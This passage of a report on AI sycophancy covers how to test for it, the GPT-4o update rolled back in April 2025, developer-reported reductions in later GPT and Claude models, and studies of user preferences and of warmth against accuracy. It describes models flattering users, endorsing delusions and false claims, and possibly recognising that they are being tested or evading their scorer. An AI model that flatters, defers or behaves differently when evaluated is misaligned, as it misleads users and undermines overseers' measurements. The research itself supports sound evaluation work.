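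With sound proposals, the model can fail in a different way, by reporting a fatal flaw. The table adds invented rates for these false alarms and two other possible outcomes of training. In the middle columns, the first percentage is for strangers' proposals and the second is for the user's.

| | Flaws found | False alarms | Gap in flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 / 50 | 10 / 5 | 30 |
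| After, less critical of everyone | 45 / 45 | 5 / 5 | 0 |
| After, harsh with everyone | 90 / 90 | 60 / 60 | 0 |
| After, more even-handed | 80 / 78 | 10 / 10 | 2 |

The last model ranks worst of the three trained models on the gap alone, and the harsh model ranks best on flaws found. But if 30% of users' proposals contain a fatal flaw, only 39% of the harsh model's warnings are correct, compared with 77% of the even-handed model's. A researcher would soon learn to ignore the harsh model. A successful model therefore finds more flaws in the user's work, keeps most of its ability to find them in strangers' work, and raises few extra false alarms.

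The evaluator should also report how often the model lists the planted flaw first and how often it lists it in the top three, because a model that raises twenty objections will often include the planted one by luck. The evaluator should score tone separately, since a model may reasonably criticize a proposal more gently when speaking to the person who wrote it, provided that it ranks the flaw just as high and makes the consequences equally clear.

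A language model can check whether a reply names the planted error, since the evaluator can supply the answer. It is less suited to judging whether other objections are valid. Even a sound proposal usually has some real weaknesses, and objections to those shouldn't count as false alarms. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), automated judges disagreed on 14.1% of one tutoring model's replies and 9.3% of another's, mostly where a reply mixed empathy, hedging and correction. Feedback on a researcher's own idea often mixes these too. The two judges in *SciIntBench* agreed on 96.3% of replies, but they only had to recognise a refusal. At least two specialists should therefore grade the objections and their order, without knowing which model wrote the reply or whose proposal it was. Someone has to remove phrases such as "your hypothesis" first, because they reveal whose proposal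 it was.

The test needs a fairly large set of proposals. Suppose the model reviews 100 flawed proposals under both labels, and finds the flaw only under the stranger's label in 35 and only under the user's label in five. The gap is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. With 400 proposals and the same proportions, the margin would be about 5.5 points.

A second message can test whether the model takes into account what the researcher knows. For example, the model might object that a study compares two clinics, one of which may treat sicker patients. If the researcher replies that a lottery assigned patients to the clinics, the model should withdraw the objection. If the researcher replies only that they have worked in the field for twenty years, the model should maintain it. A developer can count how often the model withdraws the objection in each case, before and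 after training, much like the updating and yielding rates for factual questions.

Planted errors can't show how a model responds to a sound proposal whose hypothesis might be false. An evaluator could test this with hypotheses whose results appeared after the model's training data ends, asking the model how likely each hypothesis is to be true, once when the user favours it and once when a stranger does. The difference between the two probabilities measures deference to the user, as in Atwell and colleagues' method, and the later results show whether the forecasts improved. The evaluator could also ask the model which experiment to run next, and have specialists count how many of the suggested experiments could disprove the user's hypothesis. Checking statements for errors would have found nothing wrong with the help Batista and Griffiths' participants got, because they received only true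 examples.

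## Reductions that developers report for deployed assistants

Most of the experiments so far used open models, which anyone can retrain and test. The companies behind the most widely used assistants publish much less about their training, but OpenAI and Anthropic have reported how sycophancy changed between releases. Their figures come from the models people use, but outsiders can check very little of how the companies produced those figures.

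### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before every conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

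The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

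Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose, hypothetically, that the reward is a weighted average of two signals. The primary signal scores a correction one point above agreement, and user ratings score agreement one point above a correction. Training then favours correction as long as the primary signal has more than half the weight. If that weight starts at 70% and each of three changes lowers it by eight percentage points, any one change leaves it at 62%, but all three leave it at 46%, and training favours agreement.

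Before launch, OpenAI's offline tests of the combined model, which used fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did a small A/B test, which compared the reactions of users given the new model with those of users who still had the old one. But none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and an A/B test based on ratings and usage can't show whether people like a model because it agrees with them. Some of the expert testers who tried the model said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

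The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination (stating invented facts), even if A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measure or testers' impressions. Other changes included more weight on hands-on testing and, for some releases, an early trial for volunteers.

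### What the reported figures measure

The main before-and-after figures for deployed assistants come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety tests, and Anthropic's December 2025 post *Protecting the well-being of our users*. No outside group appears to have repeated any of the measurements below.

| Reported result | Grader | Conversations | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
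| GPT-4o scores 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 | Not stated | Fixed messages resembling real traffic | Absolute score on an unexplained scale |
| Sycophancy in gpt-5-main 69% less common for free users and 75% for paid users | Not stated | Random sample of replies to real users | Relative to GPT-4o |
| Claude 4.5 models score 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1 | A model, with human spot checks | Simulated by a Claude model | Relative to Opus 4.1 |
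| Claude 4.5 models correct course in 10%, 16.5% and 37% of cases | Not stated | Real conversations with older Claude models | Absolute rate, higher is better |

### GPT-5

After the rollback, OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o version that stayed in use. OpenAI says such prompts have less effect than changes in post-training (all training after pretraining), so it trained GPT-5 directly against sycophancy. It used conversations representative of real traffic, scored the model's responses for sycophancy, and used the scores as a reward signal. The method resembles the reward penalties described earlier, but OpenAI doesn't explain how the scorer treats agreement with users who are right.

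The offline test used messages that could provoke a bad response. On this test, gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, scored 0.052, which is 64% lower than GPT-4o, the model it replaced. OpenAI's text lists the two scores in the wrong order, but its table shows which model got which. The score could be either the proportion of replies that were sycophantic or an average severity.

gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.040. OpenAI compares it only with GPT-4o, although its predecessor was o3. When Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's in the summer of 2025, it had some concern about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3. So the comparison with GPT-4o doesn't show whether people who switched from o3 to gpt-5-thinking got a less sycophantic model.

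OpenAI also doesn't say whether the offline test used the same scorer as training. If it did, part of the improvement may come from GPT-5 learning to be sycophantic in ways the scorer fails to detect.

The online result is more convincing in one respect, because it comes from replies to real users in early A/B tests rather than prompts OpenAI selected. The baseline is also the most recent GPT-4o, not the version withdrawn in April, so the reduction doesn't simply reflect the rollback. But OpenAI calls the measurement preliminary and gives neither a margin of error nor the original rate. For free users, a 69% fall would mean 138 fewer sycophantic replies per thousand if the original rate was 20%, but only about 14 fewer if it was 2%.

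### Anthropic's tests of the Claude 4.5 models

In Anthropic's automated behavioral audit, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 all scored 70–85% lower than Opus 4.1, both on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. In this audit, one Claude model acts out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges with the model being tested. Another model then judges the transcript, and people check some of its verdicts. Anthropic had already considered Opus 4.1's sycophancy very low, so the absolute improvement may be small.

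The test's long conversations are a strength because many failures appear only after the first reply. Its weakness is that a Claude model plays the user. Real people may apply kinds of pressure that the simulated user doesn't, and the tested model may detect that the conversation is artificial. In work on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic addressed this second problem by steering the model to inhibit its internal representations of being evaluated. The tests run with this steering included sycophancy. Other developers who use simulated users could do the same with steering vectors.

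Anthropic has released an open-source version of the audit, called Petri. In the company's own comparison in November 2025, its 4.5 models scored better on sycophancy than all the other leading models it tested. Anyone can rerun this comparison, unlike OpenAI's evaluation, which uses private conversations and a private scorer.

The new models did much worse on a second test, in which Anthropic had them continue real conversations where older Claude models may have been sycophantic. Anthropic later used the same method for Opus 4.7. Haiku 4.5 corrected course appropriately 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. These are success rates, so higher is better. Anthropic gives no result for Opus 4.1, so we can't tell from this test whether the new models had improved.

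The absolute correction rates are hard to interpret because Anthropic did not select conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. For example, if the rates are shares of all the conversations and only 40% needed correction, Haiku would have corrected over 90% of those and Opus a quarter. The difference between the models is large either way, even though all three had improved by broadly similar amounts in the audit.

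Anthropic attributes the difference to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had emphasised pushing back when training Haiku 4.5, but testers sometimes found this excessive, so it reduced the tendency in Opus 4.5. The explanation is plausible, but neither test's reported results show how often Haiku pushed back against users who were right, so it's unclear how much of Haiku's lead comes from better judgment and how much from disagreeing more often.

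### Later releases

Anthropic has claimed further improvements in newer Claude releases. It reported that Opus 4.7 showed half as much sycophancy as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, but many of the later claims concern alignment as a whole.

In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the automated audit. On 1 September, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reported slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in Opus 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claimed that Opus 5.5 had the best audit scores of any model so far, based on thousands of simulated scenarios.

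None of these overall results can be used as a sycophancy score, because the audit also covers behaviors such as cooperating with misuse, misleading users and taking harmful actions on the model's own initiative. A model could therefore improve overall while becoming more sycophantic, or the reverse. Results can also differ between tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, for example, reports mental health results that were only comparable to those of Opus 5.

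Mythos 5.1 also complied more often than other recent Claude models with system-prompt instructions to assert claims it could identify as false, when it assessed the harm as low. This is deference to an application's developer rather than to a user, so a test that measures agreement with users' opinions might miss it. A company that builds a product on such a model should test it with the product's own system prompt.

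Two of OpenAI's newer system cards, *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), include related tests in which simulated users hold long conversations designed to draw out failures on mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on the assistant). The score is the share of the assistant's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three topics. But a model can discourage dependence while still accepting a user's false claims, so these results don't update the sycophancy figures for GPT-5.

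Reductions from successive releases also can't be combined unless they were measured on the same test. If they were, a 70% cut in sycophancy followed by a halving would be a total reduction of 85%. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable.

### What outsiders have found

Researchers outside OpenAI have studied related behaviours. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* describes research from the City University of New York and King's College London that found safety improvements in GPT-5.2 compared with GPT-4o. It also reports that Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to encourage delusional thinking or dependence. Both results fit OpenAI's claims, but they concern later models and don't confirm that sycophancy in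 gpt-5-main fell by 69% or 75%.

Results from the outside tests of sycophantic agreement described earlier are mixed. GPT-5 still scores high on ELEPHANT, Claude Fable 5 defers to users more in assigned tasks than in conversation, and Claude Opus 5 resists users' false claims but also many of their good corrections. OpenAI and Anthropic don't report an updating rate with their reductions, so it's unclear whether their models became more selective or just harder to persuade.

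### Why a new release doesn't test a training method

Two releases of an assistant differ in many ways. For each GPT-4o update, OpenAI carried out new post-training and combined adjustments that it had tested separately. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o by far more than a single update. Its lower scores are consistent with the sycophancy reward having helped, but other training data, other reward signals or greater general ability could also have contributed. The Claude 4.5 models' improvement in the audit could likewise have several causes, and Anthropic doesn't say which changes in training produced it.

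Even a company that knows every change it made can't simply assign each one a share of the effect. In the invented example with three changes, removing any one would have kept the primary signal above half the weight and prevented the reversal, so the reversal required all three. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight models, and ten changes would take 1,024.

A developer can measure the effect of a reward that discourages sycophancy by running the final training with and without it from the same saved copy of a model, using several random seeds and keeping the other data and the amount of training the same. The difference would show what the reward adds to that particular training mix, which is usually what a developer needs to know. The result might not apply to the next release, where other training signals could make the reward unnecessary or cancel its effect.

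## What users prefer and what less agreement costs

OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update partly because users in an A/B test had responded well to it. A developer who trains a model to agree less needs to know how much user approval will fall. The answer depends on whether researchers ask people what they want, let them choose after a short trial, or follow them through weeks of use. No published experiment appears to compare users' reactions to a model before and after training or steering against sycophancy. Most of the studies below give one model different prompts, so they are only a rough guide to how users would react to a model trained to agree less.

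### What people say they want

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 228 people what support they would want when discussing a personal problem. People valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths far more from someone close to them than from an AI system, by 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations, but valued practical advice about equally from both. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* cites an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted in AI.

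These answers suggest that a less sycophantic assistant would lose little. But Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 other people discuss a problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant, and the sycophantic one scored higher on the kinds of support that people say they want from friends. It scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognition. The difference for practical advice was 0.07, which could easily be chance.

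### Ratings after one conversation

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of ratings, from three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post whose readers judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read a reply that sided with either the writer or the readers. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed participants' ratings, on scales that end at 7.

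| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, supposed author varied (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
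| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

In the live chat, the sycophantic assistant scored 13% higher for likelihood of returning and 9% higher for quality. Participants' willingness to repair the relationship fell by 10%. Participants in the imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. After non-sycophantic advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice.

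In the live chat, the prompt told the non-sycophantic assistant to treat the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable, according to the preprint of the same study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Some participants had presumably behaved well, so part of the approval gap may be a reaction to excessive criticism. The imagined conflicts largely avoid this problem because the criticism matched the readers' verdict, and participants still preferred the reply that took their side. But none of the experiments has a neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

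Participants in the live chat described the sycophantic assistant as objective or fair about as often as they did the other assistant, so asking users whether an assistant is objective would not have revealed the problem.

### Choice after a short trial

Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled assistants, all based on GPT-4o, for three turns each. The sycophantic assistant affirmed the user's views, another stayed impartial and the third challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant. Neither the topic nor the order in which people tried the assistants made a detectable difference.

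The published test statistic implies that the other two assistants got 125 and 102 of the 500 votes, though it doesn't show which got more. Since a majority put the sycophantic assistant first, it would have beaten either rival in a two-way vote, with between 55% and 80% of the votes. Still, 45% of people preferred an assistant that didn't take their side.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely to say it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say it was easiest to talk to. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they said their chosen assistant gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said its advice was the most objective.

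### Approval and results on everyday tasks

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* also measured whether people did better work. It used prompts to give GPT-5.4-mini three personas, an "objective" one that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one, and compared them with a baseline that had no persona prompt. One group of 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of these four versions. Another 198 wrote two emails and revised them after its feedback, and an AI grader scored the emails from 0 to 5. The table's first column comes from a benchmark where a simulated user repeatedly pushes a wrong answer.

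| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Discussions that lowered the user's confidence | Gain in email score | Words added to the email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 13.9% | 0.337 | 14.7 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 3.6% | 0.285 | 8.9 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 7.0% | 0.316 | 6.7 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 9.7% | 0.239 | 8.8 |

Users of the objective persona rated it substantially lower than the baseline, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust on five-point scales. The two sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the baseline on any of these ratings, so the default model may already be agreeable enough to satisfy most people. The study had no persona between the baseline and the objective one, so it can't show whether a moderate reduction in sycophancy would lower ratings by much less.

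The final emails were about equally good with all four personas. After adjustment for the first draft, the objective persona's emails scored 0.03 points higher than the baseline's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.18. The average improvement was only 0.30 points, so objective feedback could have improved the emails about one and a half times as much as the baseline's feedback, or somewhat less than it. Writing a complaint about the wrong headphones may also be too easy a task to show the benefits of frank criticism. Because the ratings and the email scores come from different people, the study doesn't show whether the users who disliked frank feedback were the ones it helped.

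### Weeks of use

Short trials can mislead if the pleasure of agreement wears off or its drawbacks take time to appear. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either discussed personal problems with one of the three assistants in 12 sessions or used no assistant. Those with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood, and this feeling grew slightly over time. They also found the conversations more helpful than the other groups did.

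They came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to preferring AI over friends and family for advice than users of the neutral assistant did. They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. Both effects are small, about 0.2 standard deviations. The topics were unwise things users had done or were considering, so effects in ordinary use may be even smaller.

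Users' preference for relationship-seeking models, a trait related to sycophancy, shrank over a four-week trial. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector to make Llama 3.1 70B more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, through humour, simulated emotion and self-disclosure. The 2,028 participants held a short conversation every weekday. At first, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. They never found the relationship-seeking versions significantly more helpful, and they liked moderate relationship-seeking better than strong.

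Kirk and colleagues show that ratings from first conversations, the kind developers usually train on, can overstate how much people will like a trait a month later. They also found that people can become more attached to a model while liking it less. Participants found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging over the month but grew sadder at the end of conversations. A developer who counted only return visits could mistake that attachment for satisfaction. Relationship-seeking isn't sycophancy, though, so these results don't show that people tire of agreement. The two trials also gave conflicting results on feeling understood, which rose in the first and fell in the second.

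None of these studies shows whether people abandon a less agreeable assistant. Cheng and colleagues measured whether people intended to return. In the three-week trial, 84% of people assigned to an assistant completed every session, and completion rates did not differ significantly between the three assistants, but participants earned a bonus for finishing. Only the companies that run assistants can observe whether ordinary users come back, and none appears to have published retention figures comparing more and less sycophantic versions of the same model.

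### Disagreement or coldness

An assistant that disagrees more often may also sound colder, and users may object to the disagreement or the tone. The objective persona's prompt included an instruction to remain respectful, but the experiment didn't vary agreement and tone separately, so the persona's low ratings could come from both.

Users seem to rate replies lower for disagreeing with them, even when the tone is the same. For the imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite its sycophantic replies to reach the opposite verdict in the same style, and participants still rated the critical versions lower. The three assistants in the choice study also had identical instructions about tone, but a second pass removed validating language from the neutral assistant's replies, which may have made them colder as well as less sycophantic.

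Friendliness can also change how people react to agreement. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four assistants. Each assistant was either complimentary or neutral in tone, and either adapted its position to the user's or kept a balanced view. Adapting to the user made a neutral assistant seem more authentic and raised trust in it, but had the opposite effect when the assistant was complimentary, perhaps because the combination looked like manipulation.

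Cheng and colleagues found a similar interaction. In their regression, sycophancy raised trust in the adviser's integrity by about 0.6 points when the reply sounded like a machine and hardly at all when it was warm. The confidence interval for the difference between these two effects only just excludes zero. Tone did not significantly change how far sycophantic replies shifted people's judgment of the conflict.

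If a developer removes only the flattery, users may therefore trust the model more than before, even though it still adopts their opinions and doesn't deserve the added trust. Among Sun and Wang's complimentary assistants, however, people trusted the one that kept a balanced view more than the one that gave way to the user's opinion. This is the most direct evidence that an assistant can be friendly and independent without losing trust, but it comes from a single topic, and the balanced assistant never told anyone they were wrong.

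Users may lose more trust in a sycophantic assistant when its agreement leads to obvious mistakes. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study of 100 people, participants whose assistant endorsed false answers relied on it only 58% of the time. Their trust fell during the task, while the control group's trust rose. Users who ask for advice about a quarrel can't catch errors in the same way.

### What training for warmth does to accuracy

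If less agreement makes a model seem cold, an obvious remedy is to make it warmer. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested how this affects a model's answers. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 assistant replies from real conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

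The warm models gave wrong answers more often on all four question sets. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points, with 8.6 on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia, but the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the original models. The warm models were already less accurate when the user stated no belief, so only about 3.6 of those points reflect greater sycophancy. Adding expressions of emotion to the wrong belief widened the gap to 12.1 points.

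Fine-tuning alone did not cause the extra errors. Three of the models were also fine-tuned on replies rewritten in a cold style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Standard tests would not have revealed the problem, because the warm models scored about as well as before on general knowledge and school mathematics, except for an 8.6-point fall in general knowledge for the smallest model. They also refused harmful requests as often as before.

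This doesn't mean that a model has to be cold to be accurate. Cold training barely changed accuracy in two of the three models, so it isn't a reliable way to reduce sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suspect that people soften the truth when they are being warm, and that fine-tuning on human conversations amplifies this link. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but nobody has yet shown that this keeps a model both warm and honest.

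### What a developer can try

In preference pairs against sycophancy, both responses should be equally warm and differ in judgment, so that the model doesn't learn to be cold as a way of being independent. A user test can then separate the effects of disagreement and coldness. In a hypothetical example, users rate the original model 4.4 out of 5, an equally warm but more independent version 4.2, and an independent but cold version 3.7. Disagreement lowers the rating by 0.2 points and coldness by another 0.5, so the developer can recover most of the loss by restoring warmth, without restoring any sycophancy. The design of Kirk and colleagues would suit such a test because a steering vector can vary agreement in small steps, and participants can't easily override it with their own instructions.

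**Users should be able to choose the tone, but not how far the model defers to them.** Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that a choice of styles would be enough to reduce sycophancy, because most people in their trial picked the sycophantic one. A choice between a warm and a plain tone carries less risk, but each setting needs its own sycophancy test. When Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher asked for warmth in the system prompt instead of training for it, the effects were smaller and less consistent, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in Qwen 32B and 12 in Llama 70B when the user stated a wrong belief.

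**Evaluations should measure both task success and ratings in the same people.** Batista and Griffiths' participants grew more confident with an agreeable model but discovered the rule less often, and a satisfaction survey alone could have made that model look successful. The task should be hard enough for good criticism to matter, and its outcome should be checkable without asking the user. Personal advice has no such outcome, so the developer can ask again some weeks later whether the user acted on the advice and how it turned out. If the less sycophantic version scores half a point lower in the first rating but no lower in the later one, the early difference is a poor reason to abandon the intervention.
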